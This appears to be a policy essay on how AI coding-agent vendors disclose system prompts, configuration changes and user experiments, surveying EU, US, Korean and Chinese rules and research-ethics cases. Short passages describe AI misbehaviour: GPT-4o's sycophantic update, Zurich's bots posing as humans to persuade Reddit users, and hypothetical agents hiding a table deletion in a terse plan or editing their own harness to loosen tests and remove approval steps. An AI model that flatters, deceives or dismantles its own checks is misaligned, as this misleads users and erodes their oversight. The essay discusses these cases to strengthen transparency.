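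A voluntary code of practice goes further for the most powerful models. Companies that sign it agree to report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and to include the system prompt. This is the clearest case in Europe of vendors agreeing to show a regulator a prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

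However, the code refers only to "the system prompt", even though one model can run under many prompts. The code also ties the report to the model, so a vendor could submit a prompt at launch and rewrite it a week later without filing a new report, unless the change undermined the report's conclusions about severe risks.

The AI Office has other ways to get a prompt. The July amendments made it the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also developed the model, which would include Claude Code and Codex. Orrick notes that the Office can request information and carry out on-site and remote inspections. If it suspected that an agent had broken Article 5 or Article 50, it could demand the relevant prompts, but vendors have no routine duty to submit them.

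### Consent before release, but not after

Articles 60 and 61 come closest to a rule on experiments. They let a provider test a high-risk system on real people before it goes on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the provider must first submit a testing plan to a national authority and get its approval, though in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The provider must also register the test and finish it within six months, which can be extended once by another six.

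Participants must give informed consent, an idea the Act borrows from research ethics. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* requires the provider to first explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration. Participants can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage. The provider must also tell them how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed, and give them a dated copy of their consent.

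Anthropic did none of this in its plan-length test, and the AI Act didn't require it to. Claude Code isn't generally a high-risk system, and it was already on the market. The Act also defines real-world testing as testing done to gather reliable data and verify that a system meets the Act's requirements, whereas Anthropic's test was about usage limits.

Even if coding agents became high-risk, these articles would not give users of a released product a right to consent. For example, someone who tries an applicant-ranking agent before its release must agree to take part, but a recruiter who uses it a month after release could be put in an A/B test without being told.

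Both articles already apply, because the EU postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But the articles have little practical effect yet on the systems listed in Annex III. Until December 2027, vendors can put those systems on the market without meeting the high-risk requirements, so they have little reason to seek permission for a test. The July amendments also extended Article 60 to AI in some regulated products.

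### What American agencies must ask for

In the United States, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets conditions for every federal agency that buys a large language model, except for national security systems. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the memo, known as M-26-04, on December 11, 2025. It implements an executive order against "woke AI" and is meant to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not address how far an agent acts on its own.

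Agencies must request at least the following:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and test results
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

None of these has to include a prompt. An agency that wants more assurance may use an enhanced tier of requests to ask about system-level prompts, particularly those on how the model should answer when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It can also ask about content filters, bias tests and any configuration meant to comply with the laws of other governments, including, in Vought's wording, US states. If the seller didn't develop the model, the agency can ask what the seller added, including its own system prompts and classifiers. This is useful because a reseller's prompt can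 change a model's behavior as much as the developer's can.

Vought also advised agencies, where practicable, not to require vendors to disclose sensitive technical data, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Agencies may ask about system prompts, so this advice apparently does not rule out their disclosure, though a vendor could argue that the exact text of its prompt is sensitive.

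The definition of neutrality bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor may therefore build in a political slant only if users can easily discover it. The same principle applied to autonomy would let a vendor make an agent ask for approval less often only if users could readily see the change.

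The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the director decides otherwise. That is nine days after the EU's first high-risk duties begin.

### How agencies have applied the memo

The Department of Energy turned Vought's memo into a standard contract clause in May 2026. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires a contractor to describe, on request, the "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior". If the contractor's product is based on another company's model, it must also disclose how it has modified that model. The memo had left such questions to each agency's judgment.

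The department also requires the contractor to give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation if they are likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of outputs. A contractor that doesn't correct a breach can lose payment or the contract.

A limit on the length of explanations, such as Anthropic's 25-word cap, might not require notice, because it is neither a safety policy nor a moderation setting. A looser permission default probably would, if the department regards permissions as part of a safety policy. The clause doesn't mention experiments. It describes AI outputs as "advisory only", which suits a chatbot better than an agent that can delete files. It also leaves out the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

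In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that the memo is too weak. Vendors can meet the minimum with generic documents because Vought didn't specify how detailed these must be. Vendors also evaluate their own models. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok gives the example of xAI's 18-month contract to supply Grok, signed in September 2025, which could run without the new terms for more than half of the time the memo is in effect.

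Hickok also objects that the public sees little of what agencies learn. Even if an agency obtained a vendor's prompt, the memo wouldn't require it to tell anyone outside the government, including other customers of the same product. It is not publicly known whether any agency has obtained one this way.

### American states, South Korea and China

State laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on severe risks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release or substantially modify a model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 doesn't mention system prompts, permission defaults or A/B tests, and a new harness prompt doesn't modify the model.

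California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer to regulating configuration. Operators must publish their protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. By default, they must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. So a state can require a specific default and a description of a specific behavior without making operators disclose the prompt. But the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, which would leave out most coding agents.

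South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or "high-impact" AI. High-impact systems include some used in health care, hiring and lending. For these, companies must also arrange human oversight and, as far as is technically possible, a way to explain the main criteria behind a result. The Act has no rule on system prompts or product experiments.

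China imposes the broadest duty to describe how a system works. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover algorithms that generate content, require companies to publish the basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms of their services. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also file details with the internet regulator and update the filing within ten working days of a change. A company could probably satisfy the publication rule with a general description that omits its prompts. The rules don't specifically require companies to tell users about experiments.

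### The gaps

The table shows which of the four kinds of disclosure each rule requires. A dash means the rule creates no such duty. No rule requires a vendor to publish a prompt, and the few duties to give notice of changes mostly benefit business or government customers.

| Rule | Publish the text | Describe the behavior | Give notice of changes | Disclose to an authority or government buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
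| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (high-risk only) | – | To professional users | Through corrected instructions | Technical documentation |
| AI Act, Article 50 | – | Only that it is an AI | – | – |
| AI Act, Article 53, with the code of practice | – | The model, to companies that build on it | – | Model documentation; the system prompt, if the company signed the code |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 (high-risk only) | – | To test participants, before release | – | The testing plan |
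| M-26-04, minimum | – | In cards and user guides | – | The same documents |
| M-26-04, enhanced tier | – | – | – | Prompts and resellers' changes, if the agency asks |
| Department of Energy clause | – | Limitations, to users | Material changes to the model, safety policies or moderation | Prompts, on request |
| California SB 53 | – | The model's uses and restrictions | When the model is new or substantially modified | Serious safety incidents |
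| California SB 243 | – | The protocol on suicide | – | Yearly reports on crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | – | That it uses AI; main criteria, if high-impact | – | – |
| China's algorithm rules | – | Principles, purpose and main mechanisms | To the regulator, for services that must file | The filing itself |

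## When may a vendor experiment on users without telling them?

The AI Act's consent rules for real-world tests no longer apply once a product is on the market. University researchers who test products or messages on people usually work under a stricter standard. That standard seldom binds companies, but critics often use it to judge company experiments.

### The standard for research on people

The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Before a study starts, researchers must explain its purpose, expected duration, procedures and foreseeable risks, and tell people they can refuse or leave without penalty. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must usually approve the study first. It checks that the researchers have kept risks low and that the likely benefits justify them. At least one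 member must have no other tie to the institution.

Whether a vendor may experiment on users without telling them depends largely on whether the study poses more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the expected harm is neither more likely nor greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations.

An IRB can also let researchers skip consent. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations*, a page from California State University San Marcos, gives the four conditions in the older version of the rule:

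1. The study poses no more than minimal risk.
2. Skipping consent won't harm the participants' rights or welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise.
4. Where appropriate, the researchers tell participants more afterwards.

The current version keeps all four and adds one about identifiable personal data. So the standard allows secret experiments only if the researcher persuades someone else that the secrecy is necessary and the risk is small. The researcher must usually also explain the study later.

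### Facebook's emotion experiment

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people through text alone. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and another saw fewer that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Users could still see the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

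Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Those who posted that week wrote roughly 200 words each, so the average drop was about a fifth of a word per person. The effect size was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call small.

The paper caused an outcry when *PNAS* published it in June 2014. It stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. But the policy didn't mention research in January 2012, when the experiment ran. Facebook added the word four months later. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked, had decided that its IRB didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

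In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended publishing the study but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Verma also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, apologized for the distress the study had caused, according to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*. In October 2014 Facebook announced a process for its own employees to review sensitive research.

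The tiny effect is only a partial defense. Facebook didn't know how large the effect would be when it started the experiment, and an average can hide a larger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed.

### The argument from Maryland

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own product tests. According to the Maryland Attorney General, a broader Maryland law has applied the federal rules since 2002 to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it. Under FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, "a person may not conduct research using a human subject" unless they follow those rules.

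In 2014 James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, asked the state's attorney general to act against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid had told some pairs of users that they were excellent matches even though its algorithm rated them as poor ones. UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?* reports that both companies denied wrongdoing.

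Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* rejected the professors' reading. The federal rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and Techdirt argued that Facebook had only been trying to improve its own service. It said that under the professors' reading, a company would need approval from an institutional review board to compare two headlines or run a taste test. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* confirms that Maryland's law uses the federal definition, so the objection applies there too.

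The argument is weaker for Facebook than for most companies, because its researchers reported a general finding about human emotion. It is strong for a typical A/B test of an agent. For example, Anthropic wanted to know whether shorter plans would help Claude Code's users stay within their rate limits, and the answer might not apply even to another coding agent.

Under this definition, a company may need consent for an experiment designed to add to general knowledge, but may not need it if it wants the same information only for itself, even though the risk to users is the same.

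No Maryland court or attorney general is known to have applied the law to an ordinary product test. Under the 2005 text of the statute, reproduced in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general could ask a court to stop unlawful research unless a federal agency had decided that an investigation was unwarranted.

### Zurich's bots on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, announced that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on its members. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments. Some of the bots posed as people with relevant experience, such as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor.

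Members of the forum didn't know they were arguing with software. According to iAfrica, the researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated the users had given informed consent. In a draft of the results, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, measured by how often the other person acknowledged changing their mind.

An ethics committee had warned that this experiment would be exceptionally challenging and had recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, the university told 404 Media in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment on Users*. The researchers didn't follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

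In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The subject was important, since anyone who wants to manipulate a forum with bots won't ask its members first. But the researchers could have studied persuasion with people who had agreed to debate an unknown mix of humans and AIs.

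The Zurich experiment was worse than a typical product test because its bots used false identities. Its lesson for vendors is that if Anthropic or OpenAI set up a committee to approve experiments on users, the committee would need the power to stop a test.

### The case for testing quietly

Companies test changes because they often guess wrong about which ones will help. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* reports that the vast majority of promising ideas prove not to be useful when technology companies test them. A vendor that stopped testing would still change its product, and users would get the bad ideas along with the good ones.

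Suppose a new instruction wastes ten minutes of each user's time a week. If the vendor gives it to all 100,000 users and takes four weeks to notice, they lose about 67,000 hours. If the vendor first tests it on 3,000 users for two weeks, only those users lose time, 1,000 hours in total. These numbers are invented, but two of Anthropic's changes in the spring of 2026 followed much the same pattern. The 40-line plans reached only a few thousand people, while the 25-word limit reached everyone using the affected models.

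In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to learn why people object to such experiments. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director printed it on every doctor's badge, others that the director put it on posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

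Meyer and colleagues did not mention consent in their scenarios. In the four studies where they analyzed comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, even though nobody had asked in that case either. A sample of health-care workers reacted to the experiments much as the public did.

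Meyer and colleagues conclude that a company's ordinary practice has often never been compared with an alternative. They argue that if it is acceptable to give everyone an untested version without consent, comparing two such versions should be no worse. They also worry that fear of an outcry will lead organizations to skip experiments or run them in secret.

### Do people dislike experiments, or the worst version?

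*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is a problem for 30%, and so is a peanut dessert, but an experiment that randomly assigns one or the other is a problem for 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments.

Meyer and colleagues' own figures for seven non-medical scenarios are compatible with this. The last column shows how many people would object to the test if everyone who disliked either policy objected and nobody disliked both.

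| Scenario | Objected to A | Objected to B | Objected to the test | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
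| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

The poverty scenario was the only one in which more people objected to the test than to A and B combined, and the margin was small. But this explanation doesn't cover every case. When Meyer and colleagues described a doctor choosing between two approved blood pressure drugs, called only A and B, participants had no reason to prefer either drug, yet they still rated the experiment lower.

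In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test below whichever policy they liked less. About a quarter objected to the test without objecting to either policy. However, 37% ranked the test best of the three.

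Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven further studies, which used different wording and included people from several Western countries. Only the exact repeat of an earlier study found experiment aversion. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the new studies had changed too much about the originals to show that the aversion is not robust.

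Some people dislike experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on how the experiment is described. Either way, Dietvorst and colleagues usefully suggest that a company can make an experiment acceptable by leaving out any version that people would find objectionable by itself. OkCupid's false match scores would fail this test, because few people would accept a dating site that lied to everyone. An agent vendor could ask whether users would accept the most restrictive version if everyone got it and knew about it.

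### What the critics reply

Most critics don't want companies to stop experimenting. Grimmelmann wrote in *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014) that "when companies do experiments, they must do them ethically", meaning with informed consent and review by an institutional review board (IRB). His essay *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) warns of "IRB laundering", in which a university avoids its own rules by leaving enough of a study to a company. That concern applies to academics who study AI agents using a vendor's data.

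Grimmelmann also argues that accepting a contract isn't the same as agreeing to an experiment. The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* makes a similar argument, citing LinkedIn's 14-page main user agreement. Users wouldn't learn from a sentence there about "improving our services" that the company might alter their feeds to study them.

Meyer and colleagues are right that consent is missing whether a vendor tests a change on some users or makes it for everyone, but a change for everyone is easier to discover. Thousands of people notice it at once, compare experiences and complain, as Claude Code's users did in April 2026. Someone in a small experiment arm who asks a colleague whether their plans have become shorter will probably hear that nothing has changed. A small experiment exposes fewer people to a bad change but makes it harder for each of them to work out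 what has happened.

One can also accept the whole argument for testing and still want notice, since Meyer and colleagues defend experiments, not secrecy. A rule requiring notice only of experiments would encourage vendors to give everyone untested versions, but a rule that also covered ordinary changes would not.

### What GPT-4o's test missed

The case for testing also depends on whether the test measures what matters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

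OpenAI published an explanation of the mistake on May 2. The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Part of the problem was that the update had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. People often like being praised, so a flattering model can score well both in training and in a test of user satisfaction. The A/B test confirmed that users liked the answers but didn't show whether the answers were good for them.

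An agent could fail in the same way. If a vendor measured plan mode by how often users approved a plan, leaving out the worrying steps would improve the score. Asking users for their opinions might not reveal the problem. In Sabour and colleagues' study, most people who discussed purchases with a secretly harmful advisor still called it helpful. Better measures would include how often users undo the agent's work a day later, or how many planted errors they find.

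Telling users about the GPT-4o test probably wouldn't have prevented the release. OpenAI had enough warning from its expert testers but gave more weight to quantitative results. An independent reviewer with the power to delay the update might have decided differently. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, to announce even subtle updates, and to let interested users try some models early and give feedback.

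### How telling people can spoil a test

People may behave differently when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. A developer who learns that their arm of an experiment limits plans to 40 lines may read each plan more carefully or ask for more detail. The vendor would then underestimate how many mistakes users miss when they don't know about the limit.

One way around this is to tell everyone the same thing. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes an experiment on whether the threat of fact-checking makes American state legislators more accurate. Some received a letter warning them about the risks of false statements, some received nothing, and some received a neutral letter saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. Comparing the two letters separates the effect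 of the warning from the effect of knowing about the study.

If a vendor gives the same general notice to every arm, the effect of the notice cancels out:

(baseline + change + notice) − (baseline + notice) = change

Notifying users works only if the notice doesn't alter how they respond to the change being tested. "We sometimes test different plan formats" is unlikely to affect their response, but "your plans are limited to 40 lines" probably would.

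Vendors can choose among several designs, and can combine them:

| Design | What the user learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General notice in advance | That tests happen, and which features they may affect | Easy to forget, and doesn't identify the test |
| Consent to a testing program | That they have joined, and may not know what is changing | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Notice afterwards | Which version they had, and what the vendor found | Can't undo any harm |
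| Opt-out | That they can refuse all tests, or one kind | Useless to people who never hear of it |

When a test depends on surprise, a vendor can ask users to consent in advance to a testing program rather than to the specific test. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments from full review even if the researchers mislead participants, as long as the participants agreed beforehand that they might be misled. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers gave similar consent, because they knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was about.

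For other tests, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the experiment at the end if advance notice would distort the results. It also notes that ordinary A/B testing usually poses minimal risk, and its strongest warnings are about sensitive or deceptive experiments.

Letting users opt out of an experiment need not distort its results much. Suppose 3% of users opt out, and the change would have affected them twice as strongly as everyone else. The true average effect is then 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.03 times the one the vendor measures, so the vendor underestimates the effect by about 3%. The error grows if many users opt out or if the change would have affected them very differently from other users, which could happen if most experts opted out.

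### Opt-outs that exist

Users of Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, can stop it from fetching experiments from Microsoft by turning off the `workbench.enableExperiments` setting. They can do this without turning off telemetry. GitHub's Copilot agent runs inside this editor, but the setting may not stop tests run on GitHub's servers.

Firefox has a checkbox that controls whether it can "install and run studies", and a page, `about:studies`, that lists the studies a browser has joined. Someone whose browser behaves oddly can check the list to see whether a study might be the cause.

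An opt-out setting protects users only if the vendor keeps to the purpose they agreed to. In December 2017, Mozilla used its channel for Firefox studies to install an add-on promoting the television series *Mr. Robot*. People who had left studies on had agreed to help test the browser, but not to receive advertising. Some users who found the unfamiliar add-on, with its cryptic description, feared it was malware, and Mozilla apologized.

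Coding agents offer users less choice about taking part in experiments. Mistral Vibe's override helps only users who know which setting to change. Refusing Claude Code's feature flags is a poor way to opt out of experiments because it also makes the agent less capable.

Letting users opt out of experiments doesn't look technically hard. A vendor could keep experiment assignments separate from the flags that turn on finished features, and give anyone who opts out the standard version.

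### When the product acts for the user

Users in Facebook's experiment saw a different selection of posts for a week and then went back to the old News Feed. But an agent in an experiment may push code, send an email or delete a database table, and neither ending the experiment nor explaining it afterwards reverses these actions.

An experiment can also harm people other than the user. Suppose a shop's agent is part of a test in which it asks fewer questions, and it wrongly guesses which of two customers should get a refund. The customer who should have been refunded never accepted the vendor's terms and may not know that the shop uses an agent at all. Institutional review boards normally consider consent from the person in the study, but here the person at risk is the customer, who isn't in the study.

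The user may also have to answer professionally for the result. A freelance programmer can't excuse a security hole by telling the client that the vendor was experimenting with the agent. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers who use generative AI must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of the particular tool. That is difficult if the vendor changes the tool's behavior for a random group of customers without telling them.

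Experiments can also make work hard to reproduce. A scientist who uses an agent to clean a data set can record the model, the software version and the exact request. A colleague who repeats all three may still get a different result because the vendor assigned the colleague to a different arm of an experiment. The scientist can estimate how much the model's output varies from run to run by repeating the task, but repeating it on the same account won't reveal the effect of the arm, because the assignment usually stays the same.

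The most serious difference is that some tests weaken the user's protection against the test itself. A person who tries a new drug can usually report feeling worse. But when a vendor tests shorter plans, it cuts the text that users read to check whether the agent is about to do something wrong. If the vendor removes the line that would have alarmed them, they are less likely to notice that anything is missing. Tests of summaries, visible reasoning and permission prompts carry the same risk, but a test of two colors for the same button doesn't.

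### Judging the forty-line plan

By the waiver conditions, Anthropic's test of shorter plans looks defensible in some ways and careless in others.

The risk was probably minimal for most users. A hobbyist building a game might have wasted some time. But if a developer asked for a plan to move a company's customer records, the agent could have shortened "delete the old table after copying it" to "clean up" to stay under 40 lines, and the developer might have approved a step they would otherwise have rejected. Nobody has reported that this happened. An IRB would probably have asked how Anthropic would know if it did, or told the company to exclude sessions connected to live systems.

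It is less clear whether the secrecy harmed users' rights and welfare. Users could still approve or reject each plan, but they lost some of the information they needed to make that decision. Plan mode encourages users to rely on the plan instead of checking each edit, and those who did so were most at risk.

Anthropic would have struggled most to show that telling people was impractical. The test was about rate limits, and a general notice about testing plan formats would hardly have changed how many tokens the agent used. Some people might have asked for longer plans, but Anthropic could have counted those requests and used them as evidence that 40 lines was too short.

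It also didn't explain the test to participants afterwards, when doing so couldn't have biased the results. The engineer replied on Hacker News only because one user had found the experiment, and most participants probably never saw the reply.

In Anthropic's favor, the test had a reasonable purpose and could have helped users, and Anthropic stopped it when early data showed little benefit. It isn't publicly known whether anyone outside the team reviewed the test beforehand, or whether the engineer also measured mistakes that users missed.

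An IRB could reasonably have let Anthropic run this test without asking each user first, but it would have had little reason to let the company skip a general notice or a message at the end. Both would have been easy to provide, and the developer who examined the software to find out why the plans were terse could have looked up the answer instead.

### The DETOUR Act

US senators have proposed making some of this compulsory. Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in 2019, and senators reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. No version became law, and the 2023 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

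The bill, best known for its ban on manipulative interfaces, would also have restricted experiments by large online services, meaning those with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. These services would have needed each user's informed consent before dividing users into groups for "behavioral or psychological experiments", and an independent review board would have had to approve the research in advance. At least every 90 days, the services would also have had to tell users about any experiments on them meant to promote engagement or product conversion, such as getting free users to subscribe.

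Facebook's emotion study would clearly have needed consent under these rules, but the plan-length test might not have. Anthropic could have argued that it was studying how much computing its software used, not how people behave, and the purpose was not to increase engagement. ChatGPT meets the size threshold, but many companies that sell coding agents do not.

The consent rule was too strict because a large service would have had to ask each user before running even a harmless behavioral test, such as comparing clicks on two button labels. It was also too narrow because a smaller vendor could have tested an agent that asked some users before deleting files but not others, without getting anyone's consent or telling them about the test.

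## What would a workable disclosure duty contain?

A better rule than the DETOUR Act's would start from what users need to know about an agent. One survey covered what people want to know about system prompts.

### What users say they want

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking people, most of whom used AI at least weekly. Of these, 68% definitely wanted transparency about system prompts, and another 21% wanted it only in certain situations. One participant wrote that for "ROUTINE or LOW-RISK interactions" seeing the prompt usually isn't necessary.

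They were divided about the form it should take, with 27% choosing the full prompt, 23% a summary, and the rest narrower options, such as an explanation of one topic. Of those who answered a question about timing, 55% wanted information when the system is updated. Most (73%) also called security risks, the main argument against publication, a valid concern.

If the participants were a random sample, the margin of error on the 89% would be about 6 percentage points. The survey is therefore good evidence that most people like these want some transparency, but the gap between full prompts and summaries could easily be due to chance. Participants had also just read an introduction to system prompts, which 12% hadn't known existed, and they gave up nothing by asking for information in a survey.

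The survey's questions were about language models in general, not agents. When participants chose which topics they wanted to hear about, instructions on tools and operation came last, with 7.6%, compared with 20.5% for safety and compliance. That topic is the closest to an agent's autonomy. People who mostly use chatbots may have little reason to care about it, but the result is still a reason not to cite this survey as evidence of public demand for notices about permissions. The survey better supports offering several levels of detail and telling people when something changes.

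### Which changes should count

A vendor can't tell users about every edit, so a disclosure duty needs a trigger, a test of which changes count. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose three:

- A large shift in what the system can do or refuses to do would require a new safety evaluation.
- A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
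- A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a classifier or access to tools, would require a log entry within a set period.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) counts a change as material if it alters the model, any of eight parts of the harness, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. One of the eight parts is the agent's standing instructions, so almost any prompt edit would count as material.

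Both proposals suit a technical log, which nobody has to read from start to finish. They would work badly as a rule for messages to users, because those messages would have to include details such as the line on goblins in Codex's prompt.

For notices to users, I would use a narrower trigger. A change counts if it alters at least one of these:

- what the agent does without approval
- what the user sees before approving
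- what the agent may reach, such as files, accounts or websites

| Change | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode becomes the default | Yes | The agent runs commands that the user used to approve |
| An instruction to sound warmer | Usually not | Approvals, explanations and access stay the same |
| The 25-word limit | Yes | The user reads less before each permission prompt |
| A fix for commands that escaped the sandbox | The fault counts, the fix doesn't | The fix restores a limit that users already expected |
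| Lower default reasoning effort | Unclear | Permissions stay the same, but the agent may ask more or fewer questions |

A tone change is harder to classify than it seems. If an instruction to be reassuring leads the agent to write "this tidies up the database" above a command that deletes a table, the instruction has changed what the user sees before approving, so it must be disclosed. A vendor can't use its own description of an edit to decide whether disclosure is required. Anthropic, for example, described the 25-word limit as a way to reduce verbosity.

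The word limit also shows a gap in the trigger. In auto mode, the user approves very few actions but can still read the agent's running commentary and interrupt. Read literally, the trigger would not cover a cut to that commentary, even though the user relies mostly on it to supervise the agent. The second condition should therefore cover what the user sees before approving an action or in time to stop it.

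People who used the agent while the sandbox fault lasted may want to check what it did. They need a notice that gives the dates, the affected versions and what might have happened, which the vendor can send once the fix is out. Nobody needs a warning that the agent now stays inside its sandbox.

Reasoning effort is the hardest case because nobody can tell from the setting how the agent's behavior will change. The vendor would have to run the same tasks before and after the change and compare the results. This resembles Abraham and Bucknall's test for drift. They warn that vendors could tune their products to a known set of test prompts, and suggest changing the set regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some prompts private.

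Anthropic's caching bug, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning, would probably not require disclosure. It made the agent worse at its work but didn't directly change approvals, explanations or access. I would accept that exclusion, since a duty to announce every loss of quality would cover a large share of software releases.

A vendor could also avoid the trigger by making changes in small steps. If it shortens plans by 10% six times, they end up 47% shorter, though each cut might seem too small to mention. Gertler and colleagues describe a similar danger in agents that edit their own harness. An agent might loosen a test, then give a new tool permission to write files, then turn off the approval requirement for that tool, and the user might not be able to tell from any single step how much control they had lost. Vendors should therefore compare each new configuration with the last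 one they announced, rather than with the one it replaces.

### Six ways to disclose

When the duty covers a change, the vendor can disclose it in several ways. These differ in cost and in how easily the vendor can technically comply while telling users nothing useful.

| Instrument | What the user gains | What it costs the vendor | How a vendor could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt publication | The exact wording, for anyone willing to study it | Competitors can copy it, and attackers can look for gaps | Move instructions into flags or classifiers, or publish one version of many |
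| Plain summary of effects | An idea of what to check | Someone has to work out the effect | Write "improved planning" |
| Dated change log | A way to match a problem to a date | Little, if software generates it | Bury the entry among fifty others |
| Configuration or experiment label | A way to tell whether a colleague has the same agent | Little, though it reveals that tests exist | Use codes that change daily |
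| Right to pin or opt out | A stable agent during a project | Support for old versions, and fewer users to test on | Let pins expire quickly, or take useful features away |
| Confidential access for auditors or regulators | An expert check on the vendor's claims | Staff time and legal exposure | Show them a configuration that few users have |

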